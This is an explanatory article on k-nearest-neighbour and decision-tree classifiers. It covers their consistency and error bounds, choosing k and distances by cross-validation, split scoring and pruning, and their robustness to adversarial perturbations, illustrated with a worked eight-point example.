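# Nearest-neighbour and decision-tree classifiers: how they predict, how well they generalise, and how robust they are to adversarial perturbation

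## How local classifiers predict, and what robustness means

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "fraud" or "legitimate" to a card payment. A learning method fits the rule to training points, which are past inputs with their labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training points most similar to a new input and gives the input their most common label. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to the input, such as "is the amount above 400?", and gives it the most common label among the training points with the same test results. Both are local classifiers because the label they give an input depends on the training points near it or in the same region.

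The idea of recognising a thing by its likeness to things seen before goes back to Alhazen's *Book of Optics*, from the early eleventh century, according to *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018). Its mathematical analysis began with two unpublished reports by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and 1952 and a paper by Cover and Hart in 1967. The standard tree-growing algorithms date from the 1980s. Practitioners now mostly use trees in ensembles, averaging their outputs (random forests) or adding them up (gradient-boosted trees). *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that, of 29 winning solutions to data-mining contests that Kaggle's blog published in 2015, 17 used the boosting package XGBoost. Practitioners also use boosted trees to detect fraud and malware, where the people who supply the inputs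 have a reason to want the wrong answer.

### Eight points, three rules

A made-up data set has two features, x₁ and x₂. Points A (1, 1), B (3, 1), C (1, 3) and D (3, 3) have label 0. Points E (2, 4), F (6, 1), G (8, 2) and H (6, 3) have label 1. E lies just above C and D, far from the other points with label 1.

The k-NN rule gives an input the most common label among its k closest training points. For a new input at (2, 3.4), the closest point is E, at a straight-line distance of 0.6, so 1-NN predicts label 1. C and D are the next closest, both at about 1.08, so 3-NN predicts label 0 by two votes to one.

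A tree must be fitted before it can predict. The usual procedure, described in *Decision Trees*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, tries every feature and every midpoint between neighbouring values of that feature. It keeps the split that leaves the labels on each side least mixed, then repeats the search within each side. On these eight points, the first split is x₁ ≤ 4.5, which separates F, G and H from the rest. The second splits the remaining points at x₂ ≤ 3.5, which separates E from A, B, C and D. Each region, or leaf, now contains training points of only one class. The input (2, 3.4) falls in the leaf with A, B, C and D, so the tree predicts label 0.

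Repeating this for a grid of inputs gives a map of each rule's decision regions:

```
          1-NN                3-NN                tree
x₂
4.7   0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1   0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1   1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
3.7   0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 1   0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1   1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
2.7   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1
1.7   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1
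0.7   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1

      x₁ runs from 0 to 8, left to right, in each map
```

The three rules agree about the lower half but differ in how they treat E. Under 1-NN, each training point has a Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training point, and E's cell is a wedge that opens upwards from (2, 3). Under 3-NN the wedge disappears, because C and D outvote E even at E's own position. The tree gives E's label to the whole strip above 3.5.

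Nearest-neighbour rules, decision trees and forests all divide the input space into regions with flat sides and predict one label in each. They are therefore piecewise constant, meaning the label can change only at the edge of a region. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) use this property to treat the methods together in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*.

### What "non-parametric" means

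Researchers usually call these methods "non-parametric", which is slightly misleading. A parametric model has a fixed number of adjustable values. For example, logistic regression on two features has three, however many points it learns from. A non-parametric rule can grow more complex as the data grow. It still involves choices, and Chen and Shah point out that a poor choice of features or distance can make prediction impossible.

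k-NN is clearly non-parametric, since such methods simply "remember" their training data, as scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors* guide puts it. A decision tree is also non-parametric, although it can look parametric because it keeps only thresholds after fitting and discards the data. The number of thresholds isn't fixed in advance. The eight points here needed two, a larger and messier set would need more, and without a depth limit a tree can grow until every training point has its own leaf.

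Chen and Shah argue that trees and their ensembles are, in a sense, weighted nearest-neighbour methods that learn from the data what "near" should mean. A tree's prediction is a vote among training points, in which those in the input's leaf get equal weight and the rest get none. At (2, 3.4), A, B, C and D each get a weight of one quarter, and E gets zero although it is the nearest point. A forest averages these weights over its trees.

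Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, define a general class of local votes in which the weights may depend on the positions of the training points but not on their labels. k-NN fits this definition, but an ordinary decision tree does not, because it uses the labels to choose its splits. A guarantee for k-NN therefore does not automatically apply to trees.

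### The best possible classifier

Real classes overlap, so no rule can be right every time. The label probability η(x) is the probability that an input x has label 1. Suppose the process behind the toy data gives label 1 with probability 0.1 wherever x₁ is at most 4.5, and with probability 0.9 elsewhere. Then η(2, 3.4) = 0.1, so E had a one-in-ten chance of getting label 1, as it did.

The Bayes optimal classifier picks the more probable label. In the example, it predicts 0 to the left of x₁ = 4.5 and 1 to the right, and it is wrong a tenth of the time on each side. Its error, R*, is 0.1, and no other rule can do better on average. A learning method is consistent if its error approaches R* as the training set grows.

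Consistency concerns only accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example in which η crosses one half so often that every input is close to a decision boundary of the Bayes optimal classifier. A small change to any input can then flip the prediction of this classifier, so although it is the most accurate, it is less robust than one that always predicts the same label.

### Measuring a small change

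An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the classifier labels differently from the original. Four measures of the size of the change are in common use. For example, moving an input from (1, 3), the position of C, to (1.6, 3.8) changes its features by 0.6 and 0.8.

- The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any feature, 0.8.
- The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance, √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.
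- The ℓ1 size is the sum of the changes, 1.4.
- The ℓ0 size is the number of features changed, 2.

The move changes the predictions of 1-NN and the tree from 0 to 1, so (1.6, 3.8) is an adversarial example for both. The 3-NN prediction stays at 0.

A smaller move would also work, though. The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction or, more exactly, the distance to the boundary that the perturbation has to cross. The radii at (1, 3) are as follows.

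| Rule | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-NN | 2.5 | 2.55 | 2.83 | 1 |
| tree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Whether 1-NN is more robust than the tree at this input depends on how the perturbation is measured. The two are equally robust under ℓ∞. The tree is less robust under ℓ2 and ℓ1, because raising x₂ alone by half a unit crosses its horizontal boundary, while reaching the diagonal 1-NN boundary takes a larger change. Under ℓ0, changing one feature is enough to change all three classifiers' predictions, since ℓ0 doesn't limit how far that feature moves.

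No single boundary is best under every measure, and this is not limited to small examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider two classes that lie on concentric spheres in high-dimensional space. The boundary that best resists ℓ∞ changes comes very close to the inner sphere in straight-line distance, and the gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

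A robustness radius describes one input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, observe that only a constant classifier could have a large radius everywhere, because any other classifier has a decision boundary. To measure the robustness of a whole classifier, they therefore consider only inputs drawn from the data distribution. Robust accuracy is the share of these inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a robustness radius of at least a stated size. Several papers, including theirs, call it astuteness.

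In this example, the test inputs (2, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 3.4) have true label 0, and (7, 2) has true label 1. Perturbation sizes are ℓ2 norms.

| Rule | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 3-NN | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| tree | 4/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |

The tree is more accurate than 1-NN and no more robust. It gets (2, 3.4) right, but with only 0.1 to spare. (3-NN comes out best because the example contains one stray point with two good neighbours. It would be rash to read more into it than that.)

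These radii are easy to measure on a plot when there are two features, but much harder to find when there are hundreds. An adversarial example gives an upper bound on the radius. A failed attack proves little, since a better attack might have succeeded, so a lower bound requires a proof or a search guaranteed to find the smallest change that alters the prediction.

### Who is attacking, and with what

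Everything so far assumes an attacker who changes the input to a trained classifier, for example by moving a payment from (1, 3) to (1, 3.6) to get past the tree. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion in its taxonomy of attacks. It separates evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, as would have happened if an attacker had added E.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, which for 1-NN includes the stored training points, and so can compute the wedge around E and aim for its edge. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Black-box access is little disadvantage against the toy tree, because an attacker can submit (1, 3) and (1, 4), then keep halving the interval to find the threshold at 3.5.

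Another black-box method is to train a substitute model on the victim model's outputs, attack the substitute, and hope that the same inputs fool the victim. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries to each, they reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's and 88.94% on Google's. They also tested whether adversarial examples transferred between models trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The decision tree was the most vulnerable model they tested, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples made for other kinds of model, while k-NN, the other local method, was comparatively resistant.

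### Two opposed expectations

There are reasons to expect local rules to be hard to fool. The standard attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the features raise the model's error fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the success of these attacks to many small changes adding up. If a model sums n features with weights of average size m, changing every feature by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by εmn. With thousands of features this shift is large, though no feature moves by more than ε. On MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, one such step made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. A piecewise-constant rule gives these attacks no direction to follow, because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundaries, where it does not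 exist. In 1-NN, distant training points carry no weight, so many tiny effects from them cannot add up. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell add a geometric reason. Real data tend to fill only a thin sheet of the input space, and a network can classify the sheet perfectly while its boundary lies just off it. 1-NN extends each training point's label outwards until a point of another class is equally close, so its boundary stays clear of the sheet if the classes are well separated and sampled densely enough.

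The same flat regions also give a reason to expect poor robustness. Predictions jump at the boundaries between regions, and ordinary fitting does little to keep those boundaries away from data points. Chen and colleagues draw ten points that a horizontal split classifies with 80% accuracy. Every point lies so close to the split that a small ℓ∞ change carries it across, so accuracy under attack falls to zero. A vertical split is only 70% accurate but stays at 70% under the same attack. The usual procedure prefers the horizontal split because it scores splits by the labels on each side and ignores the distance to the points. Nearest neighbours have a similar problem where classes mix. In the toy plots of UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, the boundaries of both 1-NN and a random forest wind between neighbouring points of different classes and pass close to many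 of them. A boundary can lie close to the data even when there is a wide gap between the classes. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri place one class on the line between 0 and 0.25 and the other between 0.5 and 1, and fit a histogram classifier, which is related to a decision tree and keeps halving crowded cells. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty and gets the second class's label by default, which puts the boundary exactly at the edge of the first class. The classifier labels the data correctly, but its robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.1 is 0.8, while a boundary in the middle of the gap would have scored 1.

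## Fitting a nearest-neighbour classifier and estimating its error

Fitting a nearest-neighbour classifier takes almost no computation, since the program only stores the training points. The user still has to choose a distance, a scale for each feature, the number of neighbours k, the weight of each neighbour's vote and a search method. Few of these choices can be worked out in advance, so in practice people compare the options on held-out labelled points. Theoretical results show how low the error can go and how much data that takes.

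### Distance and scale

Nearest-neighbour classifiers usually use ℓ2 distance. The ℓ1 distance is less influenced by a large difference in a single feature. Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, compared several distances on thirteen public data sets and found that neither ℓ1 nor ℓ2 was consistently more accurate. ℓ1 was more accurate on the Ionosphere data (90.6% against 85.7%), and ℓ2 was more accurate on the Iris data (96.3% against 94.5%). Average accuracy over all thirteen data sets was 87.8% for ℓ1 and 87.4% for ℓ2.

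Both distances depend on the units of the features. In the eight-point example, 1-NN gives the input (2, 3.4) label 1 because E is only 0.6 away. If both features are lengths in centimetres and we convert x₂ to millimetres, differences along x₂ become ten times as large, so E is now 6 away. C and D, which differ from the input by 1 along x₁ and by 4 along the new x₂, are √17 ≈ 4.12 away, so the 1-NN prediction changes to 0.

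A common remedy, and a reasonable starting point, is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the units, but it doesn't make the features equally relevant to the label. On the eight points, standardising stretches x₂ by a factor of √5 relative to x₁. By coincidence, that puts (2, 3.4) at exactly the same distance from C, D and E, so the 1-NN prediction depends on how the program breaks ties.

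### Choosing k by cross-validation

Training error is not useful for choosing k. Under 1-NN, every training point is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero however noisy the labels are, unless two identical inputs have different labels.

Cross-validation avoids this by predicting each point from the others. In five-fold cross-validation, one splits the data into five parts, predicts the labels in each part from the other four, and adds up the errors. After repeating this for every candidate k, one keeps the k with the fewest errors. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each part a single point, which is cheap for k-NN because there is no model to refit. On the eight points, with ℓ2 distance, it gives these results:

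| k | Errors | Misclassified points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 8 | C, D, E |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | E |
| 5 | 1 or 2 of 8 | E, and perhaps F |
| 7 | 8 of 8 | all |

At k = 1, the classifier mislabels C and D because the stray point E is the nearest neighbour of each. At k = 5, the result for F depends on how a tie is broken, since A and E are both 5 away from it. The last row is correct, although it looks absurd. With k = 7, all the other points vote on the one left out, and three of them share its class while four do not, so the classifier mislabels every point.

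Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi use the same effect in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996) to show that leave-one-out estimates can be far off. If the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs, any rule has a true error of one half. But with k = n − 1, the leave-one-out error is 1 whenever the two labels are equally common, which happens about 8% of the time with 100 points.

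The leave-one-out estimate is much more reliable when k is small compared with n. Removing one training point can change the prediction for a new input only if that point was among its k nearest neighbours, which has probability k/n. Devroye and colleagues use this to show that, for every data distribution, the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out estimate and the true error is at most (6k + 1)/n. For k = 5 and 10,000 training points, the root-mean-square difference is therefore at most 0.056, and it is often smaller.

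A separate validation set gives a simpler guarantee. Suppose we have m training points, try every k from 1 to m, and keep the one with the lowest error on l validation points. On average, the true error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best one by at most 2√((ln(2m) + 1)/(2l)). For m = 1,000 and l = 10,000, this is about four percentage points. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so trying many values of k loosens it only slightly.

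The score of the chosen k is too optimistic, because the selection favours values that happened to do well on those points. Nested cross-validation corrects for this by choosing k within each training part and measuring the error on points not used in that choice. Touza's comparison uses this method, with k chosen from 1 to 25 by leave-one-out. The means and standard deviations used for standardising should likewise come from the training part alone.

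### Weighting the votes and finding the neighbours

Giving closer neighbours more weight seems natural. Under unweighted 3-NN, the point (2, 3.4) gets label 0 because C and D (each 1.08 away) outvote E (0.6 away). Weighting each vote by 1/distance still gives label 0, by 1.86 to 1.67, but weighting by 1/distance² gives label 1, by 2.78 to 1.72.

No weighting of the neighbours' votes beats equal weights when data is unlimited and k is fixed, according to a 1978 theorem of Bailey and Jain that Devroye and colleagues prove. All k neighbours are then so close to the input that they are equally informative, so unequal weights gain nothing and can leave some votes with no effect. For instance, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 make 3-NN equivalent to 1-NN, because the first neighbour always outvotes the other two. With finite data, nearer neighbours are more informative and weighting can help, especially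 if k grows with the training set. But fitting each weight separately on validation data can easily overfit, because there are so many weights.

The remaining choice is how to find the neighbours. With a million training points and 100 features, an exact search that checks every point needs 100 million feature comparisons per prediction. Index structures can skip most of the points when there are few dimensions, but they lose much of this advantage when there are many. Approximate methods save time by returning points that are close but not always the closest. This does little harm if the label probability η is nearly the same at the returned points as at the true neighbours.

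Another shortcut is to split a large data set into parts, run k-NN on each, and take a majority vote. *Rates of Convergence for Large-scale Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2019) proves that, under standard smoothness conditions, this method converges at the same rate as k-NN on the full data. The result requires adjusting k to the total sample size and the number of parts, and keeping the number of parts below a limit.

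### The limit for one neighbour

Cross-validation estimates the error of one classifier on one data set. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) compares the error of 1-NN with the lowest possible error, R*, when the training set is very large.

Take an input x and its nearest training point x′. Given their positions, their labels are independent draws, which come out as 1 with probabilities η(x) and η(x′). The 1-NN rule predicts the label of x′, so it is wrong when the two draws differ. The probability of this is

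η(x)(1 − η(x′)) + (1 − η(x))η(x′).

As the training set grows, x′ gets closer to x and η(x′) approaches η(x). The probability of an error at x therefore tends to 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), and the overall error tends to the average of this over all inputs.

To compare the limit with R*, write r(x) for the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). This is the error of the Bayes optimal classifier at x, so its average is R*. Since η(1 − η) = r(1 − r), the limiting error of 1-NN is

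E[2r(1 − r)] = 2R* − 2E[r²] ≤ 2R* − 2(R*)² = 2R*(1 − R*).

The inequality holds because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. With a single neighbour, the limiting error is therefore at most twice the lowest possible error, R*. If R* is 0.10, the limiting error is at most 0.18. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that in this sense the nearest neighbour holds half the information in an infinite sample.

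How close 1-NN comes to the bound depends on how the noise is spread across inputs. In the process behind the eight points, every input has a 10% chance of getting its less likely label, and the limit of the 1-NN error is exactly 0.18. If instead a fifth of inputs are equally likely to get either label and the rest have certain labels, R* is still 0.10, but the 1-NN limit is also 0.10, because copying a neighbour's label is as good as any other guess when both labels are equally likely.

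The argument works only if η(x′) approaches η(x), so Cover and Hart assumed that η is continuous almost everywhere. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) proved the same limit for every distribution. Even if η is discontinuous, for almost every input x, η is close to η(x) on average over a small enough ball around x.

By the same formula, the probability of an error at x differs from its limit by (η(x′) − η(x))(1 − 2η(x)). This difference depends on how much η changes between x and x′, not on whether x′ is the exact nearest neighbour, which is why approximate search can work well.

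The error need not fall steadily towards the limit as training points are added. Devroye and colleagues give an example in which all class 1 inputs are at zero and class 0 inputs are spread evenly from −1,000 to 1,000. If a tenth of inputs belong to class 1, the expected error of 1-NN rises from 0.18 with one training point to 0.191 with two.

### Why k has to grow

Using more neighbours can reduce the error because the others can outvote one with an atypical label. For the process that generated the eight points, the limiting error is 0.18 for k = 1, 0.122 for k = 3 and 0.107 for k = 5. For any distribution, the limit never rises as k increases through the odd numbers. If the nearest neighbour breaks ties, an even k has the same limit as k − 1. Devroye shows in *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* that for odd k ≥ 5 the limit is at most (1 + a_k)R*, where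 a_k shrinks roughly as 0.34/√k. At k = 25, the full formula for a_k gives about 0.09, so the limit is at most about 0.109 when R* is 0.10.

A fixed k generally leaves some gap. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that k-NN closes it for every distribution if k increases with the number of training points n, but more slowly than n does. In symbols, if kₙ → ∞ and kₙ/n → 0, then

E[Rₙ] → R*,

where Rₙ is the error of kₙ-NN after training on n points. Devroye and colleagues describe this as the first proof that any rule is consistent for all distributions.

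The two conditions control different sources of error. The share of label 1 among k neighbours has random variation of order 1/√k, which vanishes only if k grows. The k neighbours also occupy a region that holds about k/n of the probability, and unless that fraction shrinks, the vote includes points too far away to reflect η at the input. Setting k to √n satisfies both conditions, although cross-validation usually gives a better value for a particular data set.

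Stone's proof must also show that a few training points cannot influence too many predictions. In two dimensions, the plane around any point can be divided into six 60-degree sectors. If two other points lie in the same sector, the one farther from the centre is closer to the other point than to the centre. Leaving ties aside, the centre can therefore be the nearest neighbour of at most one point per sector, or six in all. In higher dimensions this limit is larger, but it does not depend on the number of training points, n.

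The theorem covers some strange distributions. In an example from Devroye and colleagues, half of the inputs are rational numbers, drawn from a list with decreasing probabilities, and the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is 1 for rational inputs and 0 for the rest. Rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every input, yet the error of even 1-NN tends to zero as the training set grows. A finite number of rationals account for nearly all the probability of class 1, and a large training set contains those exact values.

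Stone's theorem does not give a sufficient sample size, and no theorem can without further assumptions. Suppose the inputs fall into a very large number of boxes, each with a label fixed in advance by a coin flip. R* is zero, since the box determines the label. But if there are far more boxes than training points, most new inputs come from boxes that contain no training points, and any method is wrong on about half of these inputs. Such a distribution exists for any method and any sample size, even 100 million.

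### Errors near the boundary

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, show that the errors a k-nearest-neighbour classifier makes because its training sample is finite occur mostly near the decision boundary. The k neighbours of an input x lie in a ball around x that contains about k/n of the probability. If η, the conditional probability of label 1, averages well above one half over that ball, the majority vote almost certainly gives label 1, and if it averages well below, label 0. Near the boundary, the average may be close to one half or on the opposite side of it from η(x), so the vote can give the less likely label.

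To make this exact, choose a probability p and a margin Δ. An input with η(x) above one half is safe if the average of η is at least 1/2 + Δ over every ball around x that has up to about probability p. The condition for label 0 is the mirror image, with 1/2 − Δ. The inputs that are not safe form the effective boundary. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the share of inputs on which k-NN disagrees with the Bayes optimal classifier is at most

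δ + (probability of the effective boundary),

with p = (k/n) / (1 − √((4/k) ln(2/δ))) and Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/k), or one half if that is smaller.

For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η is 0.1 below the midpoint and 0.9 above it. With 10,000 training points, k = 100 and δ = 0.01, p is 0.0185 and Δ is 0.23. The effective boundary consists of the inputs within 0.0053 of the midpoint, or about 1.1% of inputs. Adding δ gives 2.1%, so with 99% probability k-NN agrees with the best possible classifier on all but 2.1% of inputs.

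η can vary erratically elsewhere, provided that it stays well away from one half. In a sparse region the neighbours are far away, but the ball that contains them still has only about k/n of the probability. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta therefore measure the smoothness of η by how much it changes per unit of probability rather than per unit of distance. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so errors near the boundary are a feature of k-NN and not a by-product of the proof.

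### The cost of dimension

A neighbourhood that contains a small share of the data can still be wide when there are many features. If the inputs fill a cube evenly, with every feature running from 0 to 1, a smaller cube that holds 1% of the data has an edge of 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.01^(1/10) ≈ 0.63 in ten. In ten dimensions, the vote therefore includes points from almost two thirds of the range of every feature.

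This limits how fast the error can fall. If η changes at most in proportion to distance, using neighbours from a ball of radius s adds an error of order s. In d dimensions, a ball with k/n of the probability has a radius of order (k/n)^(1/d). The noise in the vote is of order 1/√k. The best k balances the two:

1/√k ≈ (k/n)^(1/d), so k ≈ n^(2/(d+2)) and the excess error is of order n^(−1/(d+2)).

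In ten dimensions the exponent is −1/12. Halving the excess error therefore takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as much data, compared with 16 times in two dimensions. The best k grows slowly as well. Going from a thousand training points to a million multiplies it by only about 3.2. (Robustness is another matter, since the guarantee of Wang and colleagues needs a much larger k, of order √(dn log n).)

No other method can guarantee a better rate under the same assumptions, which include a density of inputs that is neither too high nor too low anywhere. *Classification with the nearest neighbor rule in general finite dimensional spaces* (2014) also proves that k-NN attains the best possible rate when the density has a positive lower bound. It separately treats the harder case of distributions with thin tails, where an input may have no close neighbours.

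The figure of 4,096 is pessimistic for many problems, because it allows η to be close to one half for a large share of inputs. If the share of inputs with η within t of one half is instead at most proportional to t^β, the excess error of k-NN falls as n^(−(1+β)/(d+2)). With β = 1 in ten dimensions, halving the excess error takes 64 times as much data. If η is smooth and stays at least a fixed distance from one half, the number of disagreements with the Bayes optimal classifier falls exponentially in n. Classes with a clear gap between them can meet this condition even with many features.

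### Low intrinsic dimension and learned distances

The number of recorded features can also overstate the dimension that matters. Photographs of one object from different angles may have thousands of pixels, but only a few quantities determine how each one looks. If the inputs fill a two-dimensional surface evenly, the probability in a small ball grows as the square of its radius, however many features there are. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's smoothness condition depends on that probability, so their result gives the two-dimensional rate. *Minimax rates for cost-sensitive learning on manifolds with approximate nearest neighbours* (2018) cites related bounds for any space of "doubling dimension" d. Roughly, this means that about 2^d balls of half the radius can cover any ball.

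Irrelevant features destroy this advantage, because random differences along them swamp the differences that matter. One response is to learn the distance from the data. The standard form is

d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′),

where the matrix M sets the weight of each feature and of combinations of features. Ordinary ℓ2 distance is the case in which M is the identity matrix.

Touza tested this on artificial data with three relevant features, one of which determines which of the other two decides the label. Touza trained each classifier on 800 points, tested it on 3,000, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) adjusts M to raise a smooth version of leave-one-out accuracy. Large-margin nearest neighbour (LMNN) pulls points of the same class together and pushes points of other classes beyond a margin. The last two methods use an evolutionary search,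 which repeatedly varies the weights and keeps the best, to find either one weight per feature or weights that vary by region.

| Irrelevant features | ℓ2 | NCA | LMNN | Evolved weights | Evolved weights by region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 89.9% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 93.2% |
| 4 | 64.9% | 86.5% | 66.1% | 91.5% | 88.2% |
| 8 | 58.5% | 75.3% | 58.9% | 90.4% | 83.1% |

With eight irrelevant features, ordinary k-NN's accuracy falls close to chance, but learning one weight per feature by evolution preserves nearly all of it. Weights that vary by region do best when every feature is relevant, as expected from how the labels are generated. They fall behind when some features are irrelevant, because the method defines its regions using all the features, and the irrelevant ones prevent it from finding the right regions.

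The benefit on real data was much smaller. Across the thirteen public data sets, Touza found no significant overall difference between the eight distances. Evolved feature weights raised accuracy on the Glass data from 69.8% to 77.4%, but NCA lowered it on the Ecoli data from 86.3% to 74.0%. A learned distance seems worth trying when there is reason to suspect that some features are irrelevant, but it needs the same nested validation as any other choice.

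It can also make predictions less stable. With NCA and both kinds of evolved weights, cross-validation typically chose k = 1, compared with k = 6 for ℓ2 distance. Touza then added random noise to the test inputs, with a standard deviation half that of each feature. Accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points on average with one evolved weight per feature and by 3.8 with ℓ2. Touza attributes most of this to the choice of k = 1. An attacker who picks the direction of the change could do more damage than random noise.

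### Reading the validation results

Many poor choices leave a recognisable trace when one compares training error, validation error and the effect of changing one setting at a time.

| Problem | Sign in the results |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable distance or units | Validation accuracy jumps after standardising or after a switch between ℓ2 and ℓ1 |
| k too small | Training error is far below validation error, which falls as k rises |
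| k too large | Training and validation errors are both high, and both fall as k gets smaller |
| Weights too steep | Predictions hardly differ from those of 1-NN, whatever k is |
| Search too approximate | Accuracy improves when an exact search handles the same validation points |
| Irrelevant features | Accuracy improves after dropping a feature or reducing its weight |
| Selection on the reported points | Error on fresh data is clearly higher than the validation error |

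Weighting neighbours by 1/distance brings the training error to zero for every k, because each training point is at distance zero from itself and so outweighs all the others. With these weights, only the validation error is informative.

Too little data for the number of dimensions is harder to diagnose, because the validation error can fall very slowly as the training sample grows. In ten dimensions, at the rate n^(−1/12), doubling the data removes less than 6% of the excess error. A plot of validation error against sample size can therefore look as flat when the error is well above its limit as when it has reached it.

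Cover and Hart's bound helps only in the second case. If e is the limiting error of 1-NN, then R* lies between (1 − √(1 − 2e))/2 and e, so a limit of 0.18 would put R* between 0.10 and 0.18. But if 1-NN has an error of 0.18 only because its neighbours are still too far away, R* could be much lower. Fitting a different kind of classifier to the same data is often more informative. If a decision tree has a clearly lower error on the same validation points, label noise cannot explain all of the k-NN error.

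## Growing a tree or a forest and estimating its error

A decision tree does not need a distance between points. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, so converting x₂ from centimetres to millimetres multiplies any threshold on x₂ by ten and leaves every prediction the same. Instead of choosing a distance, the user chooses how to score a split, how large the tree may grow, and whether to combine many trees.

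### Scoring a split

The standard algorithm, CART, comes from a 1984 book by Leo Breiman and colleagues. It first splits the root, which holds all the training points, and then splits within each side, as it did with the eight-point data set. A group becomes a leaf when all its points have the same label or the tree reaches a size limit. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the largest immediate gain at each step and never revisits a choice.

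CART usually measures gain by the fall in Gini impurity. If a share p of a group is in class 1, the group's impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is the chance that two random draws from it have different classes. For ten points, five of each class, this is 0.50. Suppose a test sends four points of class 0 and one of class 1 to the left, and one of class 0 and four of class 1 to the right. Each side then has an impurity of 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. The average, weighted by the number of points on each side, is also 0.32, so the gain is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18.

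Choosing splits by counting errors misses useful ones. Suppose a node has seven points of class 0 and three of class 1, and a test separates four of the class 0 points from the rest. A majority vote makes three errors both before and after the split, while Gini impurity falls from 0.42 to 0.30. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared several scores on 109 data sets. Greedy trees were significantly more accurate with Gini impurity and similar scores than with the error count. The error count was better for trees fitted by exact search, so Gini impurity seems to help because the search is greedy, not because it is a better goal in itself.

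Finding the best threshold takes little computation. The program sorts the points by one feature and sweeps through them, updating the class counts as it goes. All thresholds between two neighbouring values divide the training points identically, so placing the threshold at the midpoint is a convention. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the total work of growing a tree of depth d on n points with p features as at most of order pnd log n.

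### Stopping and pruning

A tree that grows until every leaf is pure fits even the noise in its training labels, as 1-NN does. Demanding a minimum gain from each split is a risky remedy, because a split that gains nothing can prepare a very good one. CART therefore grows a large tree first and prunes it afterwards. Cost-complexity pruning looks for the subtree that minimises

training error + λ × number of leaves,

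where λ is the price of a leaf. The eight-point data set gives three candidates.

| Tree | Leaves | Training error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 4/8 | 0.5 + λ |
| Split at x₁ = 4.5 | 2 | 1/8 | 0.125 + 2λ |
| Splits at x₁ = 4.5 and x₂ = 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 3λ |

The full tree is cheapest when λ is below 0.125, and the tree with two leaves is cheapest from there to 0.375. With λ = 0.2, pruning removes the leaf that contains only E, and the remaining tree is the Bayes optimal classifier for the process behind the data. It is also harder to fool at (1, 3), where the distance to the nearest boundary rises from 0.5 to 3.5. (If the strip above 3.5 really did belong to class 1, the same pruning would be a mistake, and eight points cannot settle which is true.)

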